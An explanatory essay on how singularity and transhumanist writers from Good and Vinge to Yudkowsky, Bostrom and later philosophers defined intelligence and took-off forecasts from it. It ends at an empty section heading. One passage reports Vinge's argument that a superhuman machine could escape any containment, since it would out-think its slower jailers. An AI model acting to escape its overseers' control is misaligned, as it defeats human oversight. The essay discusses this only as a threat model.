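# How singularity and transhumanist writers defined intelligence and used it to forecast AI takeoff

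## The people, the texts and the meanings of "singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period of technological change beyond which older expectations about the future fail. By the term, most writers mean the creation of minds smarter than any human, through artificial intelligence (AI) or improved human brains. The word goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Later writers gave the word several meanings, and their forecasts depended on the meaning they chose.

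Two forerunners supplied most of the argument. I. J. Good, a British mathematician and statistician who broke codes with Alan Turing in the Second World War, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design better machines, which could design better ones still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, began speaking about a singularity in the 1980s. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, joined Good's idea to von Neumann's term "singularity". Von Neumann had apparently meant ordinary progress going ever faster. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence", and without it fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches.

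### From the Extropians to LessWrong

The idea first gained an organised following among transhumanists, who want people to use technology to escape the limits of the human body and mind. The Extropians were the transhumanist group that argued about it most. The philosopher Max More co-founded their magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 and led the Extropy Institute that grew out of it. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997, and that the group's email list was "hugely active". Most Extropians were libertarians, some of them close to anarchism. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* names the cryptocurrency pioneers Hal Finney, Nick Szabo and Wei Dai as contributors to the magazine and the email list. Academics, programmers and teenagers argued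 on the list on equal terms, and its archive preserves much of what they wrote.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the list's most insistent advocates of the Singularity, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute set out to build a self-improving AI, but within a few years its main concern was how to make such an AI safe. It later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky also ran a mailing list, SL4, for people who already took the subject for granted. The name stands for "shock level 4", the highest level on a scale he had devised to rank how radical a future a person could contemplate calmly. In 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson began writing on a shared blog, Overcoming Bias, where they debated takeoff at length in 2008. Yudkowsky's posts there became the founding texts of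 LessWrong, a community blog that opened in 2009 and still hosts much of the argument.

The same few people turn up in most of these places, and their jobs help explain how they argue. Vinge came to the problem partly through writing science fiction, where writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Hans Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University and reasoned from the computing power a robot would need to match a brain. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of products including reading machines and music synthesizers, plotted trends in hardware and extended the curves. Hanson, a health policy scholar at Berkeley in 1998 and later a professor of economics, asked how smarter machines would affect growth rates and wages.

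In the late 1990s, Nick Bostrom was in the philosophy department at the London School of Economics. He had come to these ideas through transhumanism, which The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* calls a "fractious quasi-utopian movement". He later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist, joined him. Both men put much effort into distinguishing claims that others had conflated. Yudkowsky, who had no degree or academic post, worked full time on how someone might design a self-improving mind. Unlike Kurzweil, who starts from a trend line, he usually bases his forecasts on the design of such a mind.

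### Hard and soft takeoff

These writers came to use "takeoff" for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A takeoff is hard if it lasts hours to months, and soft if it lasts years or decades. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, a post to the Extropians list, Vinge (1998) sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff.

Writers have since set different time limits for hard and soft takeoffs. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours, "without obvious precursors", while a soft one would take years and be so gradual that people might dispute when it began and ended. He named Kurzweil and Moravec as writers who expected a soft takeoff. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* defines a hard takeoff more broadly, as taking anywhere from minutes to months. In both versions, the distinction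 concerns how much time people have to react. Vinge compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and said it might be beyond any rational planning. He thought the transition would probably be very fast but hoped he was wrong, because a slow one would be "ever so much safer".

Takeoff speed is how long a takeoff lasts, regardless of when it starts. Someone can expect human-level AI in eighty years and a hard takeoff the week after, or human-level AI next year and a soft takeoff lasting until 2060. Later writers often said "slow" and "fast" instead, which caused confusion because some used "slow" for smooth growth that could reach a given level of AI sooner than the "fast" scenario would. In *Slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, Raymond Arnold of LessWrong asked people to stop using these terms and suggested going back to "hard" and "soft". Even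 with agreed terms, the length of a takeoff depends on what counts as human-level AI and what counts as far beyond it, because these mark its start and end.

### Three ways of sorting the meanings

By the late 1990s, "singularity" still had no agreed meaning, even in the Extropians' own reference pages. "There is no clear definition", Sandberg wrote in *The Singularity*, on the Transhuman Page. He reported that most people meant a time when change becomes too fast to imagine from the present and humanity turns into something posthuman, while the Extropians' FAQ used the word for the moment when technology develops fastest.

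Sandberg then tried to separate the senses. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who preferred to call the event "the Spike", reported the result in 1998:

- **Transcension:** people become something different and unknowable, by augmenting themselves or by uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer.
- **Inflexion point:** progress follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the point at which growth stops speeding up and begins to slow.
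- **Prediction horizon:** a date after which people today cannot predict or understand much of what happens.

The inflexion point is the easiest of these to write down. In Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, the corresponding model is logistic growth. If X is the stock of knowledge, K the most that anyone could ever know and r a constant, then

X′(t) = r(K − X)X.

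While X is small, the bracket is close to K and knowledge grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest at X = K/2, then slows as X approaches the ceiling. A singularity in this sense could occur without any superhuman mind existing, and growth slows after it, which is nearly the opposite of what most people expect from the word.

Bostrom's comment *Singularity and Predictability*, from the same year, drew different distinctions. It separated a time of extremely fast technological development (Verticality), the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence (Superintelligence), and a point beyond which we can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics (Unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If superintelligence arrived and technology developed extremely fast, but people had predicted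 the results quite well, then either no singularity had happened, or one had happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one worth settling so that people did not misunderstand each other.

In his replies, Vinge said he regarded Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. His two core claims were that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. As stated, the second claim is weaker than Bostrom's Unpredictability, although Vinge added that his intuition still favoured the strong version. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and general relativity, for a place where a smooth, simple model breaks down. He conceded that the word's greatest weakness was to suggest that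 something becomes infinite, which he did not mean.

Nine years later, Yudkowsky published the best-known classification on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He described three schools, each with a core claim and a strong claim. The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, which he associated with Kurzweil, is that new technology speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that the curves are smooth enough to date future inventions fairly precisely. The core claim of Vinge's Event Horizon school is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind, and its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school, which is Good's and Yudkowsky's own, is that smarter minds can make themselves smarter still.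 Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process produces superintelligence.

Yudkowsky mainly argued that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong Event Horizon claim rules out any such prediction, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that progress would be much faster than predicted, because the new minds would do the research at the speed of transistors. A forecaster therefore cannot combine the strong versions of Kurzweil's dated predictions, Vinge's limit on prediction and Good's feedback loop.

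The schools are tidier than the people in them. Yudkowsky named the Event Horizon as the original meaning, yet Vinge's 1993 paper also contains a runaway of minds building better minds, and Sandberg noted that Vinge used several senses in that one essay. The three classifications line up only roughly:

| What the word picks out | Sandberg, 1998 | Bostrom, 1998 | Yudkowsky, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
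| The pace of change | Inflexion point | Verticality | Accelerating Change |
| The arrival of greater minds | Transcension | Superintelligence | Intelligence Explosion |
| A limit on foresight | Prediction horizon | Unpredictability | Event Horizon |

By 2009 Sandberg had collected nine meanings of "singularity", including a crisis of growing complexity and a rate of progress that reaches infinity in finite time, which few if any people thought plausible. He still found the same three main groupings, and added that a singularity might be local to one system or a small group, or might spread through the whole economy. Records of past growth can support or undermine a claim about accelerating change, but Sandberg thought they probably could not show whether an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon lies ahead.

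Later writers on AI mostly kept "intelligence explosion" as the meaning of "singularity". According to LessWrong, its community focuses on this sense, and the philosopher David Chalmers treated the two terms as synonyms in *The Singularity* (2012).

### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's concept

Bostrom's and Broderick's comments were both part of Hanson's attempt to clarify what "singularity" meant. He complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998) that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. To focus the discussion on one author, he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings, including Good, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian. Each could write up to 1,500 words, he told the Extropians list that August in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (1998).

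Thirteen comments came in, mostly from science-fiction writers (Gregory Benford, David Brin and Broderick) and transhumanists, including More, Bostrom, Sandberg, Hanson himself and Yudkowsky, who was eighteen. The famous scientists did not comment. Vinge answered every commentator in writing. Then, from 6 to 19 September, anyone on the Extropians list could join the discussion, and Vinge and the commentators received every message with "singularity" in its subject line. In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) had passed on Vinge's warning that teaching might make his replies slow and brief.

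Ten days in, Hanson gave up on the plan. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept in mind, but in a post of 16 September he concluded that Vinge meant little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans." Vinge also held dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast change would then go, but Hanson thought that these were not part of the concept and that Vinge was unwilling to defend them. This was a little harsh, since Vinge had given some reasons in his replies, but Hanson was right to separate the meaning of the word from the predictions made by people who use it.

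### The form of the argument

To get from a definition of intelligence to a forecast, a writer needs a premise about what more intelligence does. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that is better than any person at all intellectual activities, observes that designing machines is one of those activities, and forecasts an intelligence explosion. If the definition changes, the premise and the forecast have to change too. If a more intelligent mind is simply a faster one, the forecaster needs a premise about how much of research is thinking and how much is waiting for experiments to finish. If intelligence is an amount of computing power, the forecaster can read a date off a hardware curve, but only by also assuming that enough hardware brings the abilities with it. Even the Accelerating Change school, which seems to need only trend lines, has to define human level before it can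 say in which year the lines reach human-level AI.

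## What the early writers meant by intelligence

To forecast a takeoff and its speed, a writer needs some way to say that one mind is more intelligent than another, and by how much. None of the early writers had a unit for measuring intelligence. Good and Bostrom compared machines with the best human minds, Vinge drew analogies with animals, and Yudkowsky tried to describe smartness from the inside. In December 1996 a member of the Extropians list told Yudkowsky that he was not measuring anything, and in 2026 two philosophers raised a similar objection to the whole field.

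### Better than the best people

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine by comparison with people, as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine has to be far better than the best human at every intellectual activity, including mathematics and law. Good therefore didn't need a scale of intelligence, because a machine that is better at everything qualifies regardless of how much each activity counts.

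Good's definition is limited because it covers only the extreme case. A machine that beats everyone at mathematics but loses to most people at law is not ultraintelligent, and the definition provides no way to measure how close it comes. It also provides no way to rank ultraintelligent machines, although Good's intelligence explosion depends on some being better than others.

Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably also have to be "ultraparallel", carrying out a huge number of operations at once. He considered machines better at routine calculation and people better at imagination.

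Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, kept the comparison with humans but loosened it. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. It could run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and he left open whether it would be conscious. Adding "practically" is sensible, since most people would still call a machine superintelligent if humans beat it in only one minor field. A machine with no social skills would presumably fail, because Bostrom listed them, but he mostly left readers to decide how many exceptions to allow and in which fields.

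The definition is also slightly circular, because it relies on "smarter", the word that needed explaining. Bostrom (1998) avoided the word in *FAQ: superintelligence*, a draft he posted to the Extropians list that August, by describing an intellect that "greatly outperforms" the best human brains. This wording has the advantage that observers can at least check performance in a field.

### Faster minds and better minds

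Vinge never defined the "greater-than-human intelligence" on which his 1993 paper depends. He listed four ways it might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. People might work so closely with computers that the people could reasonably be called superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

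Vinge came closest to defining intelligence when he compared it with evolution. Natural selection works by trial and error in the world, whereas people can ask "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought that machines running such simulations much faster still would break with the human past as sharply as people had broken with the lower animals. He did not treat test scores as evidence of such a break. He remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. People with both were common in 1993, yet Vinge said he would be surprised to see greater-than-human intelligence before 2005.

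Vinge distinguished weak from strong superhumanity while arguing that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. A prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly could spend ten years planning an escape while about five minutes passed for the jailers. Vinge called a mind like the prisoner's, human in kind but faster, weakly superhuman. He thought strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living."

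Forecasters can measure weak superhumanity by speed, since a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human's does a thousand years of thinking in a year. They have no such unit for strong superhumanity, which Vinge illustrated only with his analogy of the dog. He nevertheless believed that people would make their best guesses about the future by thinking about the strong kind. In one of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), he wrote that a speeded-up upload would be only weakly superhuman. It would not become much greater inwardly, but the outside world would still have to deal with a form of superhumanity.

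Bostrom used both terms in his FAQ draft, changing "superhumanity" to "superintelligence" and keeping the example of the dog. But he attributed the belief in strong superintelligence to "some people" and warned that the distinction might not be at all clear-cut. The dog example shows that speed cannot make up for every deficiency, but it does not show that people have one that speed cannot make up for.

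### What a mind finds obvious

In December 1996 Yudkowsky, then seventeen, thought he could explain the difference in kind. In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1996) quoted the opening of his essay *Staring into the Singularity*. There he defined smartness as "the measure of what you see as obvious" and added three further abilities: seeing things as obvious in retrospect, inventing things, and comprehending them. He traced each ability to a mind's "semantic primitives", the elements of thought that it handles whole, such as visual images, motor skills and links between cause and effect.

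| What a mind can do | What Yudkowsky thought it depends on |
|---|---|
| See something as obvious in retrospect | Which semantic primitives the mind has |
| See something as obvious | How it manipulates the primitives |
| Comprehend something | How the primitives can fit together |
| Invent something | How it manipulates the structures they form |

Yudkowsky described the gap between inventing and comprehending as "somewhat like" the gap between P and NP in complexity theory. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. Checking a completed sudoku takes a minute, but solving one may take all evening. Similarly, most people can follow a proof or appreciate a machine that they would never have thought of.

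Yudkowsky derived from the definition a kind of singularity that he called a Perceptual Transcend, a concept he said he had invented in about thirty seconds. It happens when the structures one generation had to assemble become the primitives of the next. Whatever people could comprehend before then becomes obvious in retrospect, and whatever they could have invented becomes obvious. A mind one such step beyond ours would perceive all human knowledge in a single flash, as we perceive a picture. Yudkowsky thought this would be fairly easy to engineer with enough computing power, but he conceded that it was an open question whether such a mind could also develop a qualitatively new layer of thought.

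Damien Sullivan, who posted to the list as Twirlip of Greymist (1996), liked the split between inventing and comprehending but used it to argue against its author. He argued that future minds might be vastly better than people at inventing, but that people might still be able to understand the results, at least in theory. He took the argument from the theory of computation. Some simple machines can never run certain programs, however long they work. A universal Turing machine, an abstract model of a general-purpose computer, can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and there may be no more powerful kind of computer. If a dog is like the simple machine and a person is like the universal one, there is a threshold between dogs and people but no further threshold above people.

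Yudkowsky answered that human brains could simulate the primitives of a superhuman mind only "through billions of years of labor", so the theoretical equivalence didn't matter in practice. Sullivan replied on 9 December, "You've just conceded my points, or I've never understood yours." He argued that a dog's mind running for a billion years would still not reach human thought, whereas by Yudkowsky's own account a person could eventually simulate those superhuman primitives.

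Sullivan had found a real gap in the dog analogy, but his argument supports less than he claimed. Someone who executes a program by hand for a billion years reproduces its output but might not understand any of it. The theoretical point also hardly matters for takeoff, because if the transition lasts months, or even decades, nobody has a billion years to catch up.

### Whether smartness can be measured

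The exchange with Sullivan was part of a wider quarrel. On 2 December Eric Watt Forste, another member of the list, had backed Sandberg's complaint about "singularity-worship". Forste (1996), in *Singularity-worship*, added that the recent discussions made him want to call the Singularity "just science fiction stuff". Two days later he wrote that Yudkowsky's definition offered "a measure of smartness" but that Yudkowsky had proposed no way of measuring anything.

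Forste suspected that "intelligence" covered "a whole cluster of fundamentally distinct skills", any one of which someone might one day measure. Computers are far simpler than people, he argued, yet even a desktop workstation had no general benchmark. When someone asked him to optimise a software system, he always had to ask which aspect to improve, because improving one nearly always made another worse. He thought most global improvements to very complex systems happened by accident.

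Yudkowsky answered the same evening. He agreed that people differ in their abilities. One person might be good at rotating visual images but have poor motor skills, and another might trace single causal links well but be unable to build long chains of them. But he thought these abilities could be measured. He said the SAT, the American college admissions test, measured the ability to trace single causal links, though he did not know why, and a Rubik's Cube could probably measure the handling of visual primitives. On workstations, he wrote, "my PowerCenter 120 beats my old Plus." The PowerCenter was a new Macintosh-compatible computer, and the Plus was presumably Apple's Macintosh Plus of 1986.

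Forste went further in a private letter than in the public post, denying that there was any generalised problem-solving skill. Forste argued that different skills were useful for different kinds of problem, and that words like "smartness" referred to "ill-defined bundles of skills", which nobody could measure. Yudkowsky published parts of the letter on 5 December without naming the writer, then six days later quoted one of the same passages "by permission" and named Forste.

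Forste had also called the claim about the SAT a remarkably strong assertion with no support. Yudkowsky responded with his own scores. At eleven he had scored 670 on the verbal part of the SAT and 740 on the mathematical part, the second-best result for his school year in the Midwest, whereas his IQ was a "relatively normal" 143. He was good at causal analysis, so he inferred that this was apparently what the SAT tested. This is a single case, and an unusual one, since only about two people in a thousand score as high as 143 on the usual IQ scale. Even if Yudkowsky was right about the SAT, he had shown only that a test can measure one skill, which Forste had already accepted.

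His general answer was better. He wrote that smartness and elegance are both abstractions in the mind of the observer, but that one system can usefully be called smarter than another if it can solve more problems, or solve them more elegantly. He said the most anyone could ask of such a term was that it be useful, precise and open to experiment. But in the same letter he had begun to talk about types of smartness, as Forste had from the start, and he claimed precision only for the type involved in rotating mental pictures. He admitted that the other types were "more vaguely defined" because cognitive science was still primitive.

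### Two minds and five problems

"Solves more problems" sounds like a matter of counting. Suppose two minds face five problems:

| Problem | Mind A | Mind B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prove a theorem | Solves | Fails |
| 2. Find the fault in a program | Solves | Fails |
| 3. Translate a poem | Solves | Fails |
| 4. Settle a quarrel | Fails | Solves |
| 5. Find the way out of a forest | Fails | Solves |

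A wins by three to two. But someone could divide the fourth problem into quarrels between children, quarrels between neighbours and quarrels between colleagues. If B can settle all of these and A none, B now wins by four to three, although neither mind has changed. To count problems is to give each one a weight of 1, and the result depends on who drew up the list. With a weight w for each problem, A comes out ahead only if

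w₁ + w₂ + w₃ > w₄ + w₅.

If A learns to settle quarrels, B ranks higher only if finding the way out of the forest counts for more than the theorem, the program and the poem combined (w₅ > w₁ + w₂ + w₃). If A also learns to find its way out of the forest, it can solve every problem B can and more, so everyone must rank A higher, whatever positive weights they choose.

Yudkowsky's two computers were close to this last case, since the new machine could do nearly everything the old one could and do it faster. Forste was talking about cases in which each system is better at something. Both men were right about their own examples. Good's ultraintelligent machine is also an easy case, because by definition it outperforms people at every intellectual task. Roughly human-level AI, the starting point of a takeoff, is harder to judge because it does some things better than people and others worse. Two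 observers who weight these abilities differently can date its arrival years apart even if they agree on everything it can do.

The definition has other faults. Yudkowsky joined its two conditions with "or", so if A solves more problems and B solves its problems more elegantly, each is smarter than the other. Counting solved problems also fails to rank minds that can each solve infinitely many, such as two minds that can both add any pair of numbers. To say which solves more, someone has to specify which problems come up and how often.

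The word "intelligence" is still useful, since people are smarter than dogs under almost any weights a person would choose. But a claim that intelligence has doubled, or that it grows exponentially, requires a quantity, and neither the four abilities nor the count of solved problems provides one. Yudkowsky later redefined intelligence as optimization power, roughly the ability to bring about improbably good outcomes, and on his website he describes everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier as "completely obsolete".

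### Firms and markets as superhuman minds

If intelligence depends on which problems a system can solve, the system may not have to be a single mind. During the 1998 discussion of Vinge's ideas, Sullivan argued in a post called "Singularity: been there, done that" that superhuman intelligences already existed. He had heard people say that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747, or even Microsoft Excel, but companies still make such things. A chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness, but makes decisions based on a superhuman amount of earlier processing by other people.

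Sullivan described the Western economy as an ocean of minds that exchange thoughts and desires through language, writing and prices. Large structures form out of it for a purpose and then dissolve. One had produced enormous quantities of weapons and soldiers in the Second World War, and another had sent people to the Moon. Mass literacy, reliable contracts and general trust made this possible, and places without them could not easily copy the results even when people there understood them. Sullivan thought direct links between brains would transform individual lives, but that above the level of the individual "not much would change". Training would cost less, people might be more honest with one another, and an economist might notice only a modest increase in national product.

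One of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence is a computer network that wakes up together with its users, so it is hard to rule out that humanity and its machines already form such an intelligence. The only obstacle is the phrase "wake up". Vinge was sympathetic to the idea. He said that *Metaman*, a book that treats humanity and its machines as one superorganism, had become much more plausible to him, probably with a very gentle takeoff. He also recalled an audience member at a 1982 AI conference suggesting that this version of the singularity had happened centuries ago.

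Bostrom wrote that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and because in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. Nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", for example. This passage is not in version 1.1 of the paper, which Bostrom (1997) dated 10 December 1997, but it is in the text he revised on 25 October 1998. The revision came six weeks after Sullivan's post, although Bostrom did not name anyone he was answering.

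Bostrom's example of conversation works better for science than for companies. A company can hold a conversation by having an articulate employee speak for it, and it can do most other things that its best employee can do. Bostrom's other reason was that a company is not an intellect, but he did not explain what makes something an intellect. He allowed that an ensemble of networked computers could be one. If networked people do not qualify, the difference must be how closely the parts work together or how fast they communicate.

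If large firms count as superhuman intelligences, then superhuman intelligence does not by itself produce a hard takeoff. Such firms have existed for more than a century, and they reorganise themselves and hire people to make them work better, yet none has pulled far ahead of the rest of the world within months. Anyone who expects a hard takeoff has to identify something that a machine would have and a firm lacks. Obvious candidates are thinking at electronic speed and being able to copy a good worker in an afternoon.

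### IQ as a model of intelligence

IQ is the most familiar single number for intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called *g*, for general intelligence. If *g* corresponded to something real in every mind, it would help with the problem of A and B, because skills that always rise and fall together hardly need weighting against one another.

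David Pearce, a transhumanist philosopher, did not think it did. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, called intelligence a "folk concept" and *g* "just a statistical artefact of our culture-bound IQ tests". He drew a consequence for forecasts. If intelligence really were a single innate force, or if rule-following programs were the best model of it, then exponential growth in computing power might well bring exponential growth in intelligence. If intelligence has several parts, faster hardware may improve some of them and not others. For what he called full-spectrum superintelligence, Pearce proposed six provisional requirements:

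- combining separate sensations into one running simulation of the surrounding world;
- being a single self, or having some equivalent, to which the intelligence belongs;
- understanding other minds and what they believe about one another;
- telling what is important from what is trivial;
- reasoning and solving problems in many states of consciousness, including dreams and altered states;
- pattern-matching, rule-following, and skill with mathematics and language.

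IQ tests score only what Pearce called "autistic" intelligence, a label that stereotypes autistic people. He thought this was the only kind that clearly speeds up with computing power. He described the tests as "mind-blind" because they leave out social understanding, and suggested that this omission reflects the kind of people who design them.

Pearce's explanation of why digital computers would struggle with the first requirement is much weaker than the rest of his argument. It relies on his conjecture that brains combine sensations through quantum coherence, which he acknowledged is not a mainstream view. His complaint about the tests does not depend on that conjecture. Anyone who builds a test has to decide what to leave out, and Pearce admitted that his own fourth requirement has the same problem, since people disagree bitterly about what matters. The complaint is less of a problem for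 Good and Bostrom than for anyone who treats IQ as a scale that extends beyond the human range, because Good spoke of all intellectual activities and Bostrom included social skills in his definition from the start.

Others have criticised the idea for its history. In 2024 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, descends from the twentieth-century eugenics movement and its practice of ranking people by IQ. Such a history can explain why a field prizes some abilities and neglects others, but it cannot settle whether machines will exceed people at those abilities or what would follow if they did. A forecaster who dropped the word "intelligence" and the assumptions inherited with it, and instead listed the tasks that matter for designing better machines, would still have to estimate how soon a machine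 will do them all.

### Intelligence without a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the single scale on more general grounds. They argue against the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. The model puts narrow AI below people, AGI about level with them and superintelligence above. They point out that the idea of an exponential intelligence explosion can depend on this model. A graph of the explosion plots intelligence against time, and without a linear order there is nothing to plot on the vertical axis.

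Chilson and Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. It is more general the wider the range of goals and environments. Pearce had noted that people commonly use the word in much the same way. On this definition, generality comes in degrees, but along a vast number of dimensions. They imagine someone trying to reduce these dimensions to one by sorting all cognitive tasks into types, weighting each type, scoring a system on each and combining the scores, perhaps with a penalty for gross incompetence at anything important. The system might score 3.56, but an equally plausible model would give a very different figure. The five problems above raise the same difficulty on a small scale.

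Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think human-level intelligence is a poor standard. It shifts, because observers tend to stop regarding an ability as a mark of intelligence once a machine has it, as happened with chess. It is also biased toward one species, which learns languages easily but has a tiny working memory and cannot detect electric fields in water. They add that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, but that this alone doesn't show the models match people overall. At best, a high score goes along with wider abilities in humans, for whom psychologists designed the tests.

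Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI has "strange intelligence" rather than familiar intelligence, which resembles ours in its behaviour or in how it works. A strange mind is superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, and even within one field it may combine remarkable insight with errors that few people would make. Their main example is image classifiers. Researchers can make a classifier completely mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Critics took this as proof that such programs understand nothing, but experiments in 2019 by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues indicated that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that nobody concludes humans lack general intelligence because they fall for optical illusions. A bizarre mistake or a brilliant result on one test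 is therefore only weak evidence about a system's general ability.

Their case against a complete ranking is convincing, but some systems can still be ranked. If one system can do everything another can and more, it ranks higher under any weights, and Good's definition requires only this kind of comparison. Bostrom's later definition, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, says that a superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Applying it also requires choosing the domains, but not combining scores across them. An index with arbitrary weights can also be informative if most reasonable weights give similar answers, which has to be checked case by case.

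Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything is much less likely than a system with superhuman strengths and lasting gaps. They think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as AI has a different architecture. This forecast does not follow from intelligence having many dimensions, because a machine could overtake people on every dimension, though in an odd order and at very different times. How long the gaps last depends on how quickly the machine's weakest abilities improve, which is an empirical question.

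The philosopher Susan Schneider, on whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build, argues that superintelligence need not come after "strict AGI", meaning a machine that behaves like a normal human across ordinary cognitive tasks. A system could far surpass people in most fields while still failing at something a child can do, and its makers would have to make it worse in those fields for it to pass as human. Schneider warns that someone who waits for a humanlike machine as the sign that superintelligence is near might be caught off guard.

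## Superior intelligence as a limit on prediction

Vinge could not say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, and he based his forecast of a prediction horizon on that inability. He reasoned that if people cannot describe a mind better than their own, they cannot describe the world such minds would make either. In 1998, Hanson, Bostrom and others doubted this argument for different reasons, and Vinge conceded more to them than his later interviews suggest.

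### The novelist and the goldfish

Vinge first met the problem when writing fiction. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he planned a story about the first man whose brain was linked directly to a computer. He recalled in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that when he described the plot to his younger sister, she replied, "Except for the part about the chimpanzee, it sounds pretty dull." So he wrote about the chimpanzee and put off "the important story", the one with a human hero. In "Bookworm, Run!" scientists link the brain of a chimpanzee called Norman to a computer, and Norman accidentally gains access to every file the US government holds. John W. Campbell, editor of the magazine *Analog*, bought the story.

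Norman knows everything in the files but has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, so a clever teenager could write his thoughts. The sequel, about a man, was harder to write. According to Classics of Science Fiction's *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), Campbell rejected it on the grounds that nobody could write such a story. The post calls this silly, since Campbell published stories about space travel decades before NASA existed.

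That reply deals with only part of the problem. A writer can describe a spaceship or a superhuman mind from the outside without knowing how to build one. But the writer also has to come up with the superhuman character's decisions, such as a campaign better than any real general could plan. Writers can partly get around this by spending a week on a remark that the character makes in a second, or by deciding who the murderer is before the detective arrives. Forecasters can use the first method but not the second, because they don't choose the outcome.

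By 1993 Vinge had extended the difficulty from one character to the whole future. He wrote that science-fiction writers had once been able to set their unknowable civilisations millions of years ahead, but that their most careful extrapolations now reached the unknowable in the near future, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even an empire of a few planets seemed to lie behind it, presumably because smarter minds would be in charge before anyone could found one. In *Singular Visionary*, a *Wired* interview with Kevin Kelly (1995), Vinge said he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

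Vinge supported this by comparing it to the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom, which he told Kelly was the closest precedent. He came to favour the goldfish as his example. In 2008 he told David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that a goldfish could not understand what they were doing in their interview. Mark Pesce, who interviewed Vinge in 2019, was still asking what happens when a goldfish tries to talk to a human.

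The argument runs roughly as follows:

- Within decades, minds much smarter than any person will direct the course of events.
- To foresee what a much smarter mind will do, a person would have to be about as smart.
- Nobody alive today can therefore foresee events after such minds arrive.

The novelist's problem supports the second premise, and the goldfish comparison suggests how large the gap would be. But "foresee" can mean either predicting what will happen or imagining what could happen. In July 1998 a member of the Extropians list pointed out that people in 1798 could not predict how 1898 would turn out, whereas Vinge feared that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities. As a counterexample, the member noted that in the eighteenth century Benjamin Franklin had already thought of cryonics, the preservation of the dead for later revival.

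### Whether a lesser mind can understand a greater one

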